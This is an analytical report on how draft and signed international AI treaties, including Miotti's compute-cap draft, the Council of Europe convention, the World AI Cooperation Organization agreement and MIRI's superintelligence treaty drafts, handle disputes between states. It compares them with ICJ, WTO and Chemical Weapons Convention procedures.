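# Dispute settlement between states in draft AI treaties, and what the collapse of the WTO Appellate Body shows

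## How states settle disputes over a treaty

International dispute settlement is the set of procedures that states use when they disagree about what a treaty means or whether one of them has broken it. A treaty sets out these procedures in its dispute settlement clause. A treaty on artificial intelligence needs such a clause as much as a trade agreement does. If governments agree to cap the size of AI training runs, or to let inspectors count the chips in each other's data centres, sooner or later one of them will accuse another of cheating, and the other will deny it. How the dispute then proceeds depends on the clause and on how strongly the accused state wants to stop the case.

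The handbook of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, still uses its predecessor's definition of a dispute as "a disagreement on a question of law or fact", or a conflict of legal views or interests (ICJ, 2019). Under this definition, even a disagreement between two governments over how many chips are in a building counts as a dispute.

### Consent

An international court has jurisdiction, meaning the power to decide a case, only over states that have agreed to it in some form. A domestic court, by contrast, can summon a person without their agreement. Even the UN Security Council cannot consent on a state's behalf. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ held that a Council recommendation to go to court did not give it jurisdiction regardless of what the parties wanted.

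Two states can consent to a court's jurisdiction after a dispute has begun by signing a special agreement that refers that one dispute to the court. The ICJ had received seventeen of these agreements by the end of 2018. Most concerned land borders or sea boundaries, where both sides may gain from having a settled line. A government that knows it has broken a treaty has much less reason to sign.

In a compromissory clause, states agree when they join a treaty that a later dispute may go to a named court or tribunal. Either side can then file a case alone, and the other cannot object that it never agreed. The International Court of Justice estimates that around 400 treaties in force give it jurisdiction in this way, and about a third of its first 148 cases came through such clauses. Some clauses are compulsory and some optional, and some are in a separate protocol that a state can decline to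 join. Some also allow reservations, which are statements that exempt a state from part of a treaty it joins.

The United Arab Emirates joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation against Article IX, which lets the parties take their disputes to the International Court of Justice. When Sudan relied on that article to bring a case against the Emirates, the court removed the case from its docket by nine votes to seven, according to its *The Court rejects Sudan’s Request for the indication of provisional measures* (2025). The judges did not examine whether the Emirates had done what Sudan alleged, but they added that a state which refuses the court's jurisdiction must still obey the convention. Sixteen states have made reservations to Article IX, by the count in the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *A Manifest Lack of Justice?*. Drafters can forbid such reservations, but a state that objects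 strongly enough may then stay out of the treaty altogether, and an AI treaty could lose one of the few states whose membership matters.

A state can also accept the ICJ's jurisdiction by a standing declaration, which covers legal disputes in general with any other state that has made one. This form of consent is rather fragile. Of the 193 states that were parties to the court's statute in December 2018, 73 had a declaration in force, and 55 of those declarations carried reservations. Fifteen other states had withdrawn theirs, nine of them after another state had sued them. Iceland's declaration of February 2026, printed in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank under *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, lasts only until Iceland gives notice to end it. A handbook from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs recounts that the UN Secretary-General began a campaign for more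 declarations in 2013. There were 70 at the time, so the net gain by December 2018 was three.

### The means, from loosest to tightest

Drafters usually start from Article 33 of the United Nations Charter, which applies to disputes that could endanger international peace. It requires the parties to seek a solution through negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement, regional bodies, or any other peaceful means they choose. Because the parties choose the method, a treaty that only repeats this list does not commit them to going to court.

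In consultation and negotiation, the parties decide the outcome themselves, and neither is bound until both accept it. A treaty can still set deadlines for the talks. The World Trade Organization's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* gives a state that receives a request for consultations ten days to reply and thirty to begin talking. If it misses either deadline, the complainant may immediately request a panel, normally three people who hear the case. If the talks take place but fail, the complainant may request a panel sixty days after it asked for consultations.

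Many disputes are settled through talks. *Second report on the settlement of disputes* (Reinisch, 2024), written for the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, cites the UN's Legal Counsel as saying that diplomacy settles most disputes between the UN and its members. The report also describes a case in which talks failed. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an institution in The Hague that administers arbitrations, held nine rounds of consultations with the Dutch government about office space in the Peace Palace, then began an arbitration of its own.

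In mediation an outsider helps the parties towards a settlement, and in conciliation the outsider typically studies the case and proposes terms. Neither normally decides the dispute. WTO members enter both procedures voluntarily and can end them at any time. Reinisch points out that because both sides must consent, a powerful party can disadvantage a weaker one by withholding its agreement. Some treaties make conciliation the fallback. The 2001 treaty on plant genetic resources, for example, sends a dispute to conciliation unless the parties agree otherwise, but they need not accept the proposed terms.

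Enquiry, or fact-finding, is relevant because so much of an AI dispute would be about facts, such as how many chips a building holds and what they were running, but the precedents are not encouraging. The best-known fact-finding body, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, was set up under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. As of 2017, according to Reinisch, it had conducted one formal investigation.

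A treaty can also give the decision to a political organ, such as a council or assembly in which member governments vote. Usually any party can bring a complaint there on its own. Whether the outcome is binding depends on the treaty. Under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, any member may bring a dispute to the Security Council, which can investigate it and recommend terms of settlement. The 1999 trade agreement between the European Community and South Africa went further by letting a joint Cooperation Council settle a dispute with a decision that both sides had to carry out. If that failed, either side could start an arbitration. The drawback of using a political organ is that its delegates take instructions from governments with their own interests in the result, and the outcome may depend more on the voting rule than on the merits of the case.

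In arbitration, the parties choose private individuals or jurists, typically three, to decide a single case. The arbitrators' award is binding. One side can start arbitration alone if the treaty allows it; otherwise, both must agree. A party can keep the tribunal from forming by refusing to choose its arbitrator. The usual remedy is default appointment, a rule that lets an outside authority choose instead. The WTO has such a rule for its panels. If the parties have not agreed on the members within twenty days, either can ask the organization's Director-General to pick them.

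A standing court has its judges in place before a dispute arises. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the ICJ's fifteen judges for nine-year terms, and the UN pays them from its budget. If a state has consented in advance, the other side can file a case alone, the state cannot delay it by declining to choose a judge, and the judgment binds both. But a standing court needs new judges as terms end. The WTO's Appellate Body, a standing appeals tribunal of seven members, has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments to it.

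### Four places to stop a case

Suppose that Country A accuses Country B of running a data centre that it should have declared under an AI treaty. B has up to four chances to stop the case, and they are the four blocking points:

- Consent: B joined the treaty with a reservation against its compromissory clause, so the court dismisses A's case unheard.
- Appointment: B never names its arbitrator, and the treaty gives nobody else the power to fill the seat.
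- Adoption: the tribunal finds for A, but its ruling takes effect only if the treaty's council approves it, and B objects.
- Compliance: the ruling is final and B keeps the data centre running.

Not every procedure has all four points. ICJ judgments, for instance, bind without a vote of governments, so there is no adoption stage to block. The consequences for the blocking state also depend on which point it uses. If B stops the case at consent or appointment, no independent body ever establishes what was in the building, and B can go on denying everything. By the compliance stage, a tribunal has examined the evidence and ruled against B, and other governments can cite that ruling when they decide whether to retaliate. A drafter who cannot make B obey may therefore still gain something by ensuring that B can refuse only at the compliance stage.

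### Positive and negative consensus

When governments must set up a tribunal or adopt its ruling, the outcome can depend on the rule for handling disagreement among them. If a council of ten must approve a ruling against one of its members, positive consensus means that the ruling passes only if no member present objects. The losing member can therefore block it even if the other nine are in favour. Silence counts as agreement, and so in effect does absence. If three members are absent and the other seven say nothing, the ruling passes.

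Under negative consensus, a ruling passes unless every member present agrees to reject it. If ten members attend, all ten must agree, including the state that won, so the loser would have to persuade the winner to give up its victory. Under positive consensus, a single objection is enough to block the ruling. A two-thirds vote falls between the two, because the ruling needs seven of the ten votes and the loser can block it with the support of three other members.

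The WTO uses both rules. Its Dispute Settlement Body, the meeting of all members that runs the dispute system, creates panels by negative consensus, so the accused state cannot stop one from forming. The same rule covers adopting rulings and authorizing retaliation against a state that does not comply. Decisions without this exception, such as appointments to the Appellate Body, require positive consensus. Positive consensus is also the normal practice elsewhere in the WTO, where a handful of the 166 members can hold up a large group. Van den Bossche's *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision-making* describes how a few members in February 2025 blocked a request by 66 others to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the WTO's rules. Positive consensus does ensure that no government is outvoted on an obligation it never accepted, and powerful states may join more readily on those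 terms. But negative consensus protects only the decisions to which the drafters attach it, so a state can still block a case at any step that requires positive consensus.

### Disputes with the agency itself

In the examples above, states accuse other states. An AI treaty might also create an agency with the power to inspect data centres or order clusters of chips shut down, and a state could then have a dispute with the agency itself. If the agency orders B to switch off a cluster, for example, B might reply that the cluster is under the legal limit or that the agency has no power to give such an order. A may have no part in this dispute. The agency might also seek a ruling against B, for instance if B turns its inspectors away.

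Readers and drafters can easily confuse disputes between states with disputes between a state and the treaty's agency. A clause that covers "any dispute between the Parties" lets state A bring a case against state B for hiding chips. But the agency is not a party to the treaty that created it, so B cannot use the clause to challenge a shutdown order, and the agency cannot use it to pursue B for locking its inspectors out. Neither dispute can go to the International Court of Justice, where only states can be parties to cases. A treaty that lets states sue each other but offers no remedy against the agency also gives a government a respectable reason to disobey the agency's orders, since it has nowhere to contest them.

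Reinisch describes several ways round the problem, including arbitration between the organization and the state. The 1947 agreement between the UN and the United States on the UN headquarters in New York provides for three arbitrators, one named by each side and a third chosen by those two, or by the president of the ICJ if they cannot agree. In 1988, after American legislators had moved to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN, the ICJ advised that the United States was obliged to arbitrate. Reinisch found no sign that the agreement has ever led to an arbitration. The agreement also gives nobody the power to act if the United States never names its own arbitrator.

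Another method uses advisory opinions, which the ICJ gives on legal questions at the request of certain UN bodies. A treaty can require the organization to request an opinion and both sides to treat it as binding. But the state cannot request an opinion itself, and a new AI agency would first need authority to do so. The founding agreements of several international financial institutions let the institution's own organs interpret the text, so the institution decides the extent of its own powers. A state can also challenge an organization indirectly by suing other members. Libya did this when it brought the United Kingdom and the United States before the ICJ over the Lockerbie bombing and used the case to challenge Security Council sanctions. Under an AI treaty, the state being sued could raise the challenge instead. If state A sued state B for ignoring a shutdown order, B might answer that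 the order was unlawful, and the court would have to rule on the powers of an agency that is not a party to the case.

So few cases are public that it is hard to tell how well any of this would work against a determined state. Reinisch cites a 2016 count by the British lawyer Michael Wood, who found only four publicly known arbitrations between an international organization and a state. The cases Reinisch describes often concern matters such as tax on staff pensions, which are very different from an order to switch off a country's largest computers.

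The chips will often belong to a company. International organizations commonly have immunity from national courts, so a company that loses its cluster to an agency's order may not be able to sue at home. The University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026) reports that the International Law Commission adopted draft guidelines on disputes involving international organizations on first reading on 29 May 2026. The guidelines uphold the immunity but also call on organizations to offer private parties a reasonable alternative to the courts, such as arbitration. Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, stressed that guidelines are recommendations. Unless the treaty provides a forum, the company can only hope that its government takes up the claim, and the government would have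 the same trouble finding a court that can hear a case against the agency.

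## What published AI drafts and signed AI treaties say about disputes

AI treaties and drafts differ far more in what they forbid than in how they handle complaints. A 2023 draft would ban the largest AI systems worldwide, and a 2024 European convention deals with human rights. Under either, a state with a complaint can ask for talks but cannot take the other state to a court or tribunal without its agreement. A third text, signed in Shanghai in 2026, founds an organization for cooperation on AI, and published accounts of it mention no procedure for disputes.

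### A ban on large systems, enforced by consultation

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete draft treaty intended as a template for governments. It would ban any AI system, civilian or military, whose development takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Governments would have to regulate systems that take between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations and ban human-level AI of any size.

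The dispute settlement clause, Article XII, is one sentence long. Parties that disagree about the treaty's interpretation or application "shall consult together" to try to settle the matter by negotiation or "other peaceful means of the parties' choice", in accordance with Article 33 of the UN Charter. Consultation is therefore compulsory, but every later step needs both sides' agreement.

The draft's definitions could easily produce a dispute. They count only operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now commonly train large models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster. Suppose Country B trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, nearly all 8-bit, and declares that it is far below the cap. Country A replies that this reading would make the treaty pointless. Country A has a good argument, but the draft gives nobody the power to rule on it.

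The next day, A can ask B for consultations. Unlike the WTO rules, Article XII sets no deadline for B's answer. If B does consult, it can still refuse mediation, arbitration and the International Court of Justice, which leaves A no further step under the article. B has then stopped the case at the first blocking point, consent, without needing a reservation.

Under other articles, A could also call B's leader on a hotline that the treaty would set up, or raise the matter at the conference of the parties, which meets in Geneva at least once a year. But A might wait months for the next meeting, and B could finish training the model before then. The conference's task is to review how the treaty is working, and the draft gives it no power to find a party in breach and no voting rule.

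A could also go to the UN Security Council. Article II obliges each party to report to the Council when it suspects "an individual or group" of developing a highly dangerous system. The phrase fits a company or a criminal gang better than a foreign government, so B might dispute A's right to use Article II, although A could still go to the Council under the UN Charter. The veto is a bigger obstacle, because the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, are permanent members of the Council and can each veto binding measures against themselves.

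A would also have trouble proving its claims. Under Article V, states report their own large concentrations of advanced chips and promise to negotiate a protocol that would let independent evaluators investigate inside their borders. The parties also promise to negotiate the creation of an agency to verify compliance. The treaty enters into force 60 days after the second ratification, so the ban could bind A and B before any inspector has the right to enter a building. In a dispute, A would then be relying on intelligence reports that B denies.

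If the parties created the agency, Article XII would not cover its disputes with governments, because the article applies only to disputes between "two or more States Parties".

B can also withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must describe those events in its notice, but no one else judges whether they are serious enough. The ban would still bind B during the six months, so withdrawal does not excuse the model it has already trained, but it does limit how long A's complaint is worth pursuing.

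Miotti credits three models for the draft: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, also from 2023. The wording of Article XII is very close to that of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Article XIV (*Settlement of Disputes*), with some parts missing. Article XIV calls for "expeditious" settlement and lists the convention's own organs and, "by mutual consent", the International Court of Justice as possible forums. It also covers disputes between a state and the organization that runs the convention.

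Leaving the court out of A matters very little, since two states that both want a judgment can always sign a special agreement to submit their case. The organs would have been more useful, because a council that already meets regularly is easier to turn to than a tribunal that the parties must first create. However, the Chemical Weapons Convention lists them among means "of the parties' choice", so its dispute clause does not force an accused state to accept them. The most serious omission is probably disputes between states and the organization itself. Miotti's future agency would enforce the treaty and adjust the caps, which would give governments good reason to quarrel with it.

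### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Governments negotiated this treaty, unlike Miotti's draft, and it sets no cap on computing power. The parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, mostly through measures that each government chooses.

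Article 29 leaves disputing parties to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice, which may include the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all the states that have joined. Article 23 gives the Conference the task of "facilitating, where necessary, the friendly settlement of disputes" about the convention's application.

Suppose that state B's immigration service uses an AI system to reject visa applicants, many of them citizens of state A, and gives them too little information to contest the decision. Article 14 of this convention requires parties to provide such information and a way to complain where AI systems significantly affect human rights. A tells B that it has broken this article. B replies by citing a limit in the same article, under which the duty applies only so far as B's other international obligations require a remedy and its domestic legal system allows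 one.

The next day, A can ask for negotiations. If B will not change its position, A can ask the Secretary General of the Council of Europe to convene the Conference. The Secretary General does so "whenever necessary", and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, the organization's executive body, requests it. A cannot call the meeting alone, and if A is outside the Council of Europe, as the United States is, it also has no vote in the Committee of Ministers.

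Once the Conference meets, it can help the two sides settle and can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention. A recommendation that visa applicants need a particular kind of notice would help A politically, but Article 23 gives the Conference no power to order B to change its system.

The article also leaves the voting rule for recommendations to the Conference's rules of procedure, which the parties must adopt by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force. A government that expects complaints could insist, before any are made, that recommendations require consensus too. This would give it a veto over any recommendation about its own conduct.

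The convention relies much more on national authorities than on complaints between governments. Under Article 14, the people affected must have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, Article 26 requires each country to establish or designate effective mechanisms to oversee compliance with the convention's obligations as put into its own law. A's rejected visa applicants would therefore complain to an authority in B. The parties must also report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, which gives other governments a regular opportunity to ask difficult questions.

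B may be able to avoid even this by arguing that the convention does not cover the subject. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention and does not require a party to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these activities must still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions. If B describes its visa system as a security measure, A can object that ordinary immigration control does not qualify. But no tribunal can decide the point, so B's description stands unless B changes it.

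A third exception covers research and development on AI systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception would normally cover a country that trains a very large model and keeps it in the laboratory. So even if the convention had its own court, it would be of little use in a dispute over the kind of training run that Miotti's draft would ban.

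Nobody can test the procedure yet. The EU and ten countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and Israel, signed the convention on the first day, according to the European Commission's (2025) proposal for the EU to conclude it. Signing alone does not make a state a party. According to Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed by August 2026 and none had ratified. While none has ratified, A has no Conference to write to, and B has no obligation under the convention to answer.

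### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China promoted the agreement that founds the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed it on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By 9 November the ministry counted 38 founding members and said that China had been the first to ratify, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

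The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress decided on 6 November to ratify the agreement. The text of the decision, printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is a single sentence that approves the agreement and mentions no reservation. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force.

Magliveras describes the agreement's rules on purposes, organs, voting, money, membership and withdrawal, but mentions no dispute settlement clause. The list of the agreement's contents in Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency on the organization's plans, does not include one either. These omissions suggest that the agreement has no such clause but do not prove it, because Magliveras does not discuss Articles 11 to 14 or Article 16, and founding agreements often deal with disputes near the end.

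The members may have little to dispute. The organization deals only with civilian AI, and its functions include matching supply with demand among its members, helping them build AI capacity, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source work. Xinhua reports that membership will not bring unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. If state A discovered a huge undeclared training run in state B, the run would not breach any of the provisions that Magliveras describes.

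Disputes over money are more likely. Members must pay annual contributions, and a member that withdraws, which takes at least a year's notice, still owes any unpaid contributions. The organization may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council, the decision-making body of all members, approves and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. Suppose the Council accepts a large donation from an AI company and A believes the company is buying influence over technical standards. A's dispute is then with the organization as much as with any other member. A could immediately raise the matter with the Council, but the Council also approved the donation.

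The Council's voting rule is less vulnerable to a single objector than the WTO's positive consensus. Under Article 7, at least two-thirds of the members must attend. They first try to reach consensus, and if they cannot "after every effort has been exhausted", a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. China could not block a decision alone. If all 38 founding members join and vote, a decision needs 26 votes in favour, so it takes 13 members to defeat it. Thirteen members could also prevent a vote by staying away, because the remaining 25 would be one short of the required attendance.

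With 29 members, at least 20 would have to attend a meeting, and a decision would need 14 votes if all 20 voted. Magliveras calculates that any 13 members could carry a decision, but 13 votes out of 20 are only 65 per cent. Magliveras also warns that the organization could begin work with three members, of whom two could hold a meeting and one could carry a decision. One member could do this only if the other abstained and the rules did not count an abstention as a vote. But the concern is reasonable, because with so few members the Council would provide very little independent judgment of a dispute between two of them.

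A member can still delay a decision by proposing more talks, because the Council must exhaust every effort at consensus before it votes. Magliveras expects the Council's rules of procedure to supply many of the details that the agreement lacks. If those rules let a majority decide when talks have failed, a single member can delay the vote but not stop it. If ending the talks requires consensus, the two-thirds rule will have little effect, because any member could prevent a vote. Even a successful vote would settle a dispute only if the Council has the power to decide whether a member has broken the agreement, and Magliveras does not describe such a power.

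### Whether states would have refused stronger clauses

Defenders of weak dispute clauses usually argue that powerful states would not sign stronger ones. Past treaties give this some support. States have attached reservations to the Genocide Convention's clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice, and several withdrew their general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction after another state sued them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no dispute settlement clause at all. States that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted intrusive inspections of their chemical industries, but disputes under it can go to the court only if both sides agree. A clause that lets one side take a military AI dispute to court without the other's agreement would therefore probably drive away some of the states that matter most.

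The defence explains Miotti's Article XII less well. No government negotiated the draft, so none had refused anything stronger. The draft would also require states to give up large AI systems, even for their armed forces, which is a far greater demand than a deadline for replying to a complaint. And Article XII omits some provisions that governments had already accepted in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A more charitable explanation is that Miotti left the institutions for later. The agency did not yet exist, so there was no council to send disputes to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organization, filled this gap in its own treaty drafts with an Executive Council of state representatives that decides whether a party has broken the treaty.

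The Council of Europe convention is a better test, because governments did negotiate it. The committee's chair prepared the *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) after a first reading, combining provisions that had preliminary agreement with the chair's own proposals. The Committee of Ministers adopted the final text on 17 May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. To confirm the defence, one would look for a proposal for compulsory arbitration that a group of states rejected during these negotiations. The weak final clause cannot establish this by itself, since negotiators may just as well have copied a familiar formula that nobody thought worth arguing about.

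The negotiators also had less to fear from a strong clause than the drafters of an arms control treaty would, because they had already excluded national defence and let governments keep security activities outside the convention. A tribunal could have dealt with visa systems and welfare algorithms without examining military computers, although states might still have worried about how it would read the exclusions. The weak clause also hasn't brought the quick ratification expected of it. Almost two years after the first signatures, Magliveras found no ratifications. Governments delay ratification for many reasons, however, and a stronger clause might have made them slower still.

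The defence is weakest against clauses that bind only the states that accept them. One example is *Article 11* of the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, published by the UN Environment Programme. Parties to a dispute first negotiate and may then jointly ask a third party to mediate. A state may also declare, when it joins or later, that it accepts arbitration, the International Court of Justice or both as compulsory for disputes that remain unresolved. If two states have both accepted arbitration, either can start a case against the other without asking for consent again. A state that wants neither option can join the convention without making a declaration.

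An AI treaty could let states opt in to arbitration by making a declaration, and it would lose no signatories by doing so. The option would probably not bind a great power that intended to cheat, since that state would not make the declaration. But smaller states could use it to settle disputes with one another, and a government's refusal to accept arbitration would be public from the start. Drafters could also set a deadline for consultations, let one party call a meeting of the conference, and extend the clause to disputes with the treaty's agency. None of these changes would force a state into court, so powerful states' refusal to accept compulsory judgment is a poor reason to leave them out.

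The table compares the three AI texts with the two older conventions.

| Text | Date and status | Forum for disputes | Can one side start the case? | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's compute-cap draft | 2023, unsigned proposal | Consultations, then any peaceful means both sides choose | It can demand consultations; anything more needs both sides | Only if both accept a settlement or a binding procedure |
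| Council of Europe convention | Opened for signature September 2024; no ratifications by August 2026 | Negotiation, other means both sides choose, help from the Conference of the Parties | It can seek negotiations but cannot convene the Conference alone | The Conference can only recommend or help the sides to agree |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement | Signed July 2026; China ratified in November 2026 | None mentioned by Magliveras or Xinhua; the Council takes general decisions | No procedure mentioned | No procedure mentioned |
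| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993, in force | Negotiation, the convention's organs, the International Court of Justice | Only by mutual consent for the court | A court judgment binds |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | 1985, in force | Negotiation and mediation; arbitration or the International Court of Justice for states that accept them | Yes, if both sides have accepted the same forum in advance | Yes, for arbitration and the court |

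## Disputes decided by a political council: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published two drafts of a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In both, an Executive Council of governments decides whether a state has broken the rules. A state can bring a complaint to the Council without the accused state's consent, whereas Miotti's draft lets the accused refuse any step after consultation. The two MIRI drafts differ on who sits on the Council and how it votes, and therefore on whether it could ever rule against the United States or China.

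MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* came out in September 2025 alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a revised text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI calls the September treaty a starting point and warns that its staff are not policy experts.

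Both drafts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Waiting for proof that an AI had this ability would be unsafe, so the drafts regulate training. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require states to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility.

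Two definitions in MIRI's drafts would shorten many disputes. The first closes the 8-bit loophole in Miotti's by counting the higher of the total operations in whatever format the developer used and their 16-bit equivalent. A run of 10²⁵ 8-bit operations is therefore at least ten times the limit. The second presumes that a run was aimed at superintelligence if it exceeds the limits and the treaty's agency did not authorize it, so the accuser does not have to prove what the other government intended.

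### Five days to answer

The dispute settlement clause, Article XI, is almost the same in both versions. Suppose state A concludes from satellite images and electricity records that state B has an undeclared data centre. A notifies B and informs the Executive Council and the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical staff. B must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days.

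If the answer does not settle the matter, A can ask the Council to help adjudicate it. B cannot prevent this by staying silent, because an unanswered complaint is still unresolved. The Council provides any relevant information it holds and may ask the technical staff to compile documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution.

State A can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the Council approves it, State B must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No state has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

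However, both A and B must approve the members of the inspection team. The technical staff keep lists of approved inspectors, which should speed up selection if B has already accepted enough names. If B rejects everyone, neither draft lets an outside authority choose the team. B could then hold up an inspection that the Council has approved, much as a state can hold up an arbitration when the treaty has no rule for default appointment.

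If the Council determines that B violated the treaty, it can issue binding orders that impose extra monitoring or restrictions on B's AI activities, or that require B to give up AI hardware. It can only call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, so these measures would depend on the willingness of other governments.

Some arms control treaties do not even provide the power to give binding orders. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, neither the Executive Council nor the Conference can impose a resolution of a dispute, according to *Article VI*, a commentary on the Federation of American Scientists website.

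Speed was the drafters' main concern. Scher and colleagues explain that they set a timetable of hours and days in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before resorting to Protective Actions. But the deadlines apply only to B's replies. Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's ruling, so a case could take months while B's chips kept running. The September treaty has a better rule for technical changes, such as a new limit on training. The Council has 24 hours to seek consensus and must then vote. The same rule would work for complaints, perhaps with a few more days for an inspection.

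### What came from the Chemical Weapons Convention

MIRI took much of this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, as its *Article XI Dispute Resolution* explains. The convention's Article IX gives a state up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. MIRI halved this to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and thinks even that may be too long. MIRI cites Article XII of the convention as a precedent for recommending sanctions and for bringing serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

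MIRI modelled the Executive Council's role in disputes on Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but made that role much bigger. Under Article XIV, the convention's Council may mediate by offering its good offices (help in bringing the two sides together), urging them to start a procedure of their choice and recommending a time limit. The article does not affect the convention's separate rules on compliance and sanctions. MIRI put disputes, compliance and sanctions in one article, so the body that helps two states settle a dispute can also find one of them in breach and take away its chips.

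MIRI's Article XI omits both of the roles that Article XIV of the convention gives the International Court of Justice. Under the convention, states can refer a dispute to the court by mutual consent, and the convention's Council or Conference can request an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorizes it.

Losing referral by consent matters as little here as in Miotti's draft, but advisory opinions would be useful. For example, if B argued that the treaty's agency had no power to lower the training limit, the Council could ask the court about the agency's powers without B's consent. The court would have no chips of its own to protect, but it might take far longer to answer than MIRI's timetable allows.

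The drafts' procedures are also poorly suited to disputes with the agency itself, which the convention covers. MIRI's Article XI lets a state raise any concern about the treaty's implementation, but the next step is a notice to another party, and the agency is not a party. The September treaty does let a state appeal to the Council if the agency takes too long to review a training run.

Most complaints would probably be about something less serious than a secret data centre. Both drafts require each state to register its large chip clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days, and some governments will surely be late. A political council can handle such lapses well. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, the organization that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention has successfully managed a range of shortfalls through informal clarification,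 technical assistance and decisions by its Council that set targets. A dispute with a great power that denies training a banned system would be much harder to settle, and the outcome would depend on the Council's membership and voting rule.

### Eight votes out of fifteen, or two out of two

The September treaty gives the Executive Council 15 seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. The Conference of the Parties, in which every party has one vote, elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Each Council member has one vote, the permanent members have no veto, and a finding of breach needs a majority.

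If all 15 members attend, eight votes are enough to find the United States in breach. The United States may vote on its own case, because the treaty has no rule against it. To block the finding, it would need seven other members to vote no or abstain. Even if all five permanent members voted together, the ten elected members could outvote them.

The number of votes needed is less clear when some members are absent. The quorum, or minimum attendance, is two-thirds of the Council, or ten members. If a majority means more than half of those present, six votes are enough when only ten members attend. If it means more than half of the whole Council, the accusers still need eight, so the United States could block the decision with the support of only two of the other nine members present.

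The treaty does not settle which count applies. Article X requires approval by "a majority of the Executive Council" for an inspection, which suggests eight votes. For technical changes, however, the treaty requires a majority of members "present and voting", which normally excludes abstentions. If the same rule applied to a breach, two members could outvote the accused state while seven members abstained. Adding one sentence before governments sign would remove the doubt. Afterwards, changing the voting procedure would require an amendment, which any single party can defeat.

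Members could also prevent a vote by staying away, but six would have to do so. If only the five permanent members stayed away, the other ten would be exactly enough for a quorum.

The Council's elections are a weaker point. Five of the ten elected seats come up each year. If the Conference failed to fill them one year, the Council would still have ten members, but a second failure would leave it with five. Assuming the quorum is two-thirds of all 15 seats, the Council could then make no decisions. The treaty does not set the majority needed for these elections, and it leaves details about the seats to an annex that MIRI has not written. If governments later chose positive consensus for elections, one state could empty the elected seats within two years, much as the United States emptied the WTO's Appellate Body.

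The Council in the November agreement starts with two members, the United States and China. "All proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", and a proposal without consensus fails. The agreement does not define "proactive", and Article XI has no voting rule of its own for finding a breach. The missing rule makes no difference while the Council has two members, because consensus and a majority would both require two votes. Either country could therefore block a finding that it is in breach.

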